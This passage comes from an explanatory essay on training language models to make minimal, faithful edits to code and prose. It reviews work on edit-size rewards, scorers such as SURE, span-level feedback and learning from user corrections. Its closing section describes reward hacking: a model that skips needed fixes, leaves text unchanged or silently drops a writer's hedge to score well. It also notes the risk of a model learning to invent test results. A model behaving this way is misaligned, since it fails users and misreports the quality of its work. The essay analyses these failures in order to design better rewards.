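The models had trained only on artificial bugs in Python, so the researchers tested whether the habit carried over to realistic work using Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training cut the excess from 0.114 to 0.060, while the pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The results are encouraging, but the models fixed so few bugs that the edit sizes come from only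 a small and probably easy part of the collection.

### Why prose is harder

Nobody knows the smallest set of changes that would fix the engineer's note, let alone a ten-page report, so a program can't calculate how many extra changes a response made the way it can for code.

People can disagree about the right edit to even a single sentence. *Rationalize and Align* (Cao, Ye and Ng, 2025) gives the example of a request to fix the grammar in a sentence about a CEO who, "along with his advisors, were confident" in a plan "which they spent months developing". An older editing model changes only "were" to "was". The paper's own model also changes "spent" to "had spent", on the grounds that the work came before the confidence. Many careful writers would leave "spent" alone. Whether adding "had" counts as a correction or an excess edit depends on which version the researcher chooses as the reference.

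Cao and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match one reference, although many revisions may be valid. They found no suitable reward model for text editing, so they trained one to predict which sampled edits would score higher on standard measures. Most of these measures compare an edit with human references. The reward model can therefore judge texts that have no reference, but its standard for a good edit still largely depends on references.

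In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) present SURE, a model that compares a correction with the original sentence. It gives an overall score and separate scores for grammar, fluency and faithfulness, which is how well the correction preserves the original's meaning and intent. They also trained SURE to predict whether a correction had fixed each marked error, to stop it from relying on fluency alone.

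The training data consist of 2,400 pairs of corrections, with preferences from three language models rather than people. The team kept a pair only if all three models agreed on which correction was better overall. For the separate qualities, agreement between two of the three was enough.

The faithfulness labels are the hardest to check. On pairs from SEEDA, the collection of human judgments by Kobayashi and colleagues, the three models' majority verdict matched the human preference 81% of the time on fluency but only 49% of the time on faithfulness, which is no better than chance. SEEDA records which correction people thought was better, not which one they thought was more faithful, so the models may have judged faithfulness well while people preferred corrections for other reasons. In a more direct test, four people judged 50 of the pairs that the team had kept. They reached a consensus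 on faithfulness for 25, and the models' labels matched it on 21, which is a good result but from a very small sample.

Some training pairs included free rewrites of the original. To find out what these contributed, the team trained SURE with and without them and measured how often its choices matched people's:

| Pairs from SEEDA | Human judgments | Without rewrites | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
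| A rewriting system against a traditional one | Edit by edit | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| A rewriting system against a traditional one | Whole sentence | 74.3% | 76.4% |
| Two traditional systems | Edit by edit | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Two traditional systems | Whole sentence | 61.1% | 57.4% |

The rewrites made SURE better at identifying a good rewrite but worse at choosing between two conservative corrections. A company that wants careful proofreading needs a scorer that can choose between such corrections, so a single scorer may not suit every request.

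SURE also doesn't take the request as an input. An output that rewords the whole pump note but keeps every claim could get a high faithfulness score, although the engineer asked only for spelling and grammar. Edit distance would be high for that rewording but would barely change with the loss of "probably", so the two measures work better together. Ryu and colleagues built SURE to evaluate correction systems and did not use it to train one.

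### Feedback on marked spans

Scores show how good an output is, but not which words to change. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked people to highlight the parts of a response they liked or disliked and to say why. A language model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time. Each rewrite produced a pair of texts that differed mainly in one place, and the newer text was treated as the preferred one.

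This took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better response. Four people then compared the trained models' outputs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. The model trained on stepwise rewrites scored 1,634, compared with 1,465 for one trained on ordinary side-by-side choices, though the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The base model had 8 billion parameters, and its task was to answer questions about documents, not to edit them.

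Applied to the pump note, the same idea would turn output B into a series of versions:

1. B as the model wrote it
2. The same text with "probably" restored
3. The same text with the two failures restored as well
4. The same text with "don't order more" in place of "hold further orders"

Each version is paired with the one before it and marked as preferred. The first two are almost equally polished and differ only in whether they keep the engineer's doubt, so smoother wording can't explain the preference. The method would work even if every output had dropped the word, because the restored version supplies the missing contrast. In many cases, a program could restore the original words without a language model, but raters would need a screen that lets them mark deletions.

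Training on such similar texts can fail. When CH-Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO on the stepwise pairs, training sometimes broke down completely. They got better results with a variant designed for pairs of similar texts.

### Learning from users' corrections

An engineer who receives output B may put "probably" back before sending the note. The company can collect that correction for free, and it comes from the person who knows best what the note should say.

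Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model use a user's past corrections to infer a written description of their preferences, such as "bullet points" or "informal", and add it to later prompts. This avoids retraining the model for each user. A description such as "keep my hedges" could work the same way, but the study used GPT-4 to play the user and tested the method on summaries and emails that the model had written itself.

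A company can also use corrections for training. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to do it:

- The model can imitate the corrected text.
- It can learn to prefer the corrected text to its own output.
- It can treat the amount of correction as a cost and try to reduce it.

Suppose the engineer restores "probably" but doesn't notice that the failures are missing. A model that imitates the corrected note will learn to leave the failures out. The preference for the corrected note over B is still valid, because the corrected note is better, even though it isn't good. The penalty for B is too low, because it counts only the damage that the engineer noticed. An engineer who sends B without reading it gives it a penalty of zero, the same as a perfect proofread.

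Misra and colleagues prove that the methods have different strengths. They get the best results by training several models and gradually shifting toward the one whose outputs need the least correction. But their proofs assume that a user always has some chance of turning any output into the best one, and that chance may be tiny if people rarely notice dropped content.

Users also make changes that a model couldn't have predicted. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical visits for which clinicians had edited AI-drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support, such as a test result it had never received. A model that imitates those notes may learn to invent test results.

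Their solution is to split each correction into separate changes, undo those that the input doesn't support or that reflect personal taste, and train on the rest. They tested it on hospital discharge summaries, using simulated corrections based on clinician-written summaries. Training on all the corrections increased unsupported content. Training on the filtered corrections kept much of the improvement and largely avoided that increase.

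Filtering should be easier when the model was editing the user's text. If the engineer restores a word from the original, the model could have predicted the correction, because that word was in its input. A program could find such cases by comparing the original, the model's output and the version the engineer sent. This would produce fairly clean examples of unwanted changes, but only of those that users notice.

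### How a model could exploit the reward

A model trained to make small edits may avoid edits that the user needs. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeated their experiment with exactly one bug per program. The DPO model's excess was only 0.013, but its pass rate fell from 0.745 before training to 0.640. Reinforcement learning avoided this problem, probably because it penalized repairs that failed the tests. The model trained this way had an excess of 0.024 and a pass rate of 0.753.

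Prose has no such tests. Suppose a company applied the reward for passing repairs to the pump note, counting words instead of code tokens and using output A as the smallest correct edit:

| Output | Words changed | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's note, unchanged | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| A, the faithful proofread | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A without "probably" | 4 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| A with "hold further orders" | 5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

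The model would get the highest reward for leaving the note unchanged. It would also get a higher reward for deleting the engineer's doubt than for a mostly harmless rewording. Setting negative excesses to zero would remove the bonus for doing nothing, but the unchanged note would still score the same as the proofread version. The reward therefore needs a separate score for the corrections the user requested, and its penalty for other changes should depend on their harm as well as their size.

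The right balance depends on the request, as it did for Li and colleagues. The penalty for rewording should be heavy when the user asks for a proofread and almost zero when they ask for a rewrite, but the penalty for changing a claim should be heavy in both cases.

A learned score for harm can miss some unrequested alterations, just as human raters do, and training would then favor those alterations. A company could check for this by having people who haven't seen the scores look for unrequested alterations in samples of outputs from before and after training.
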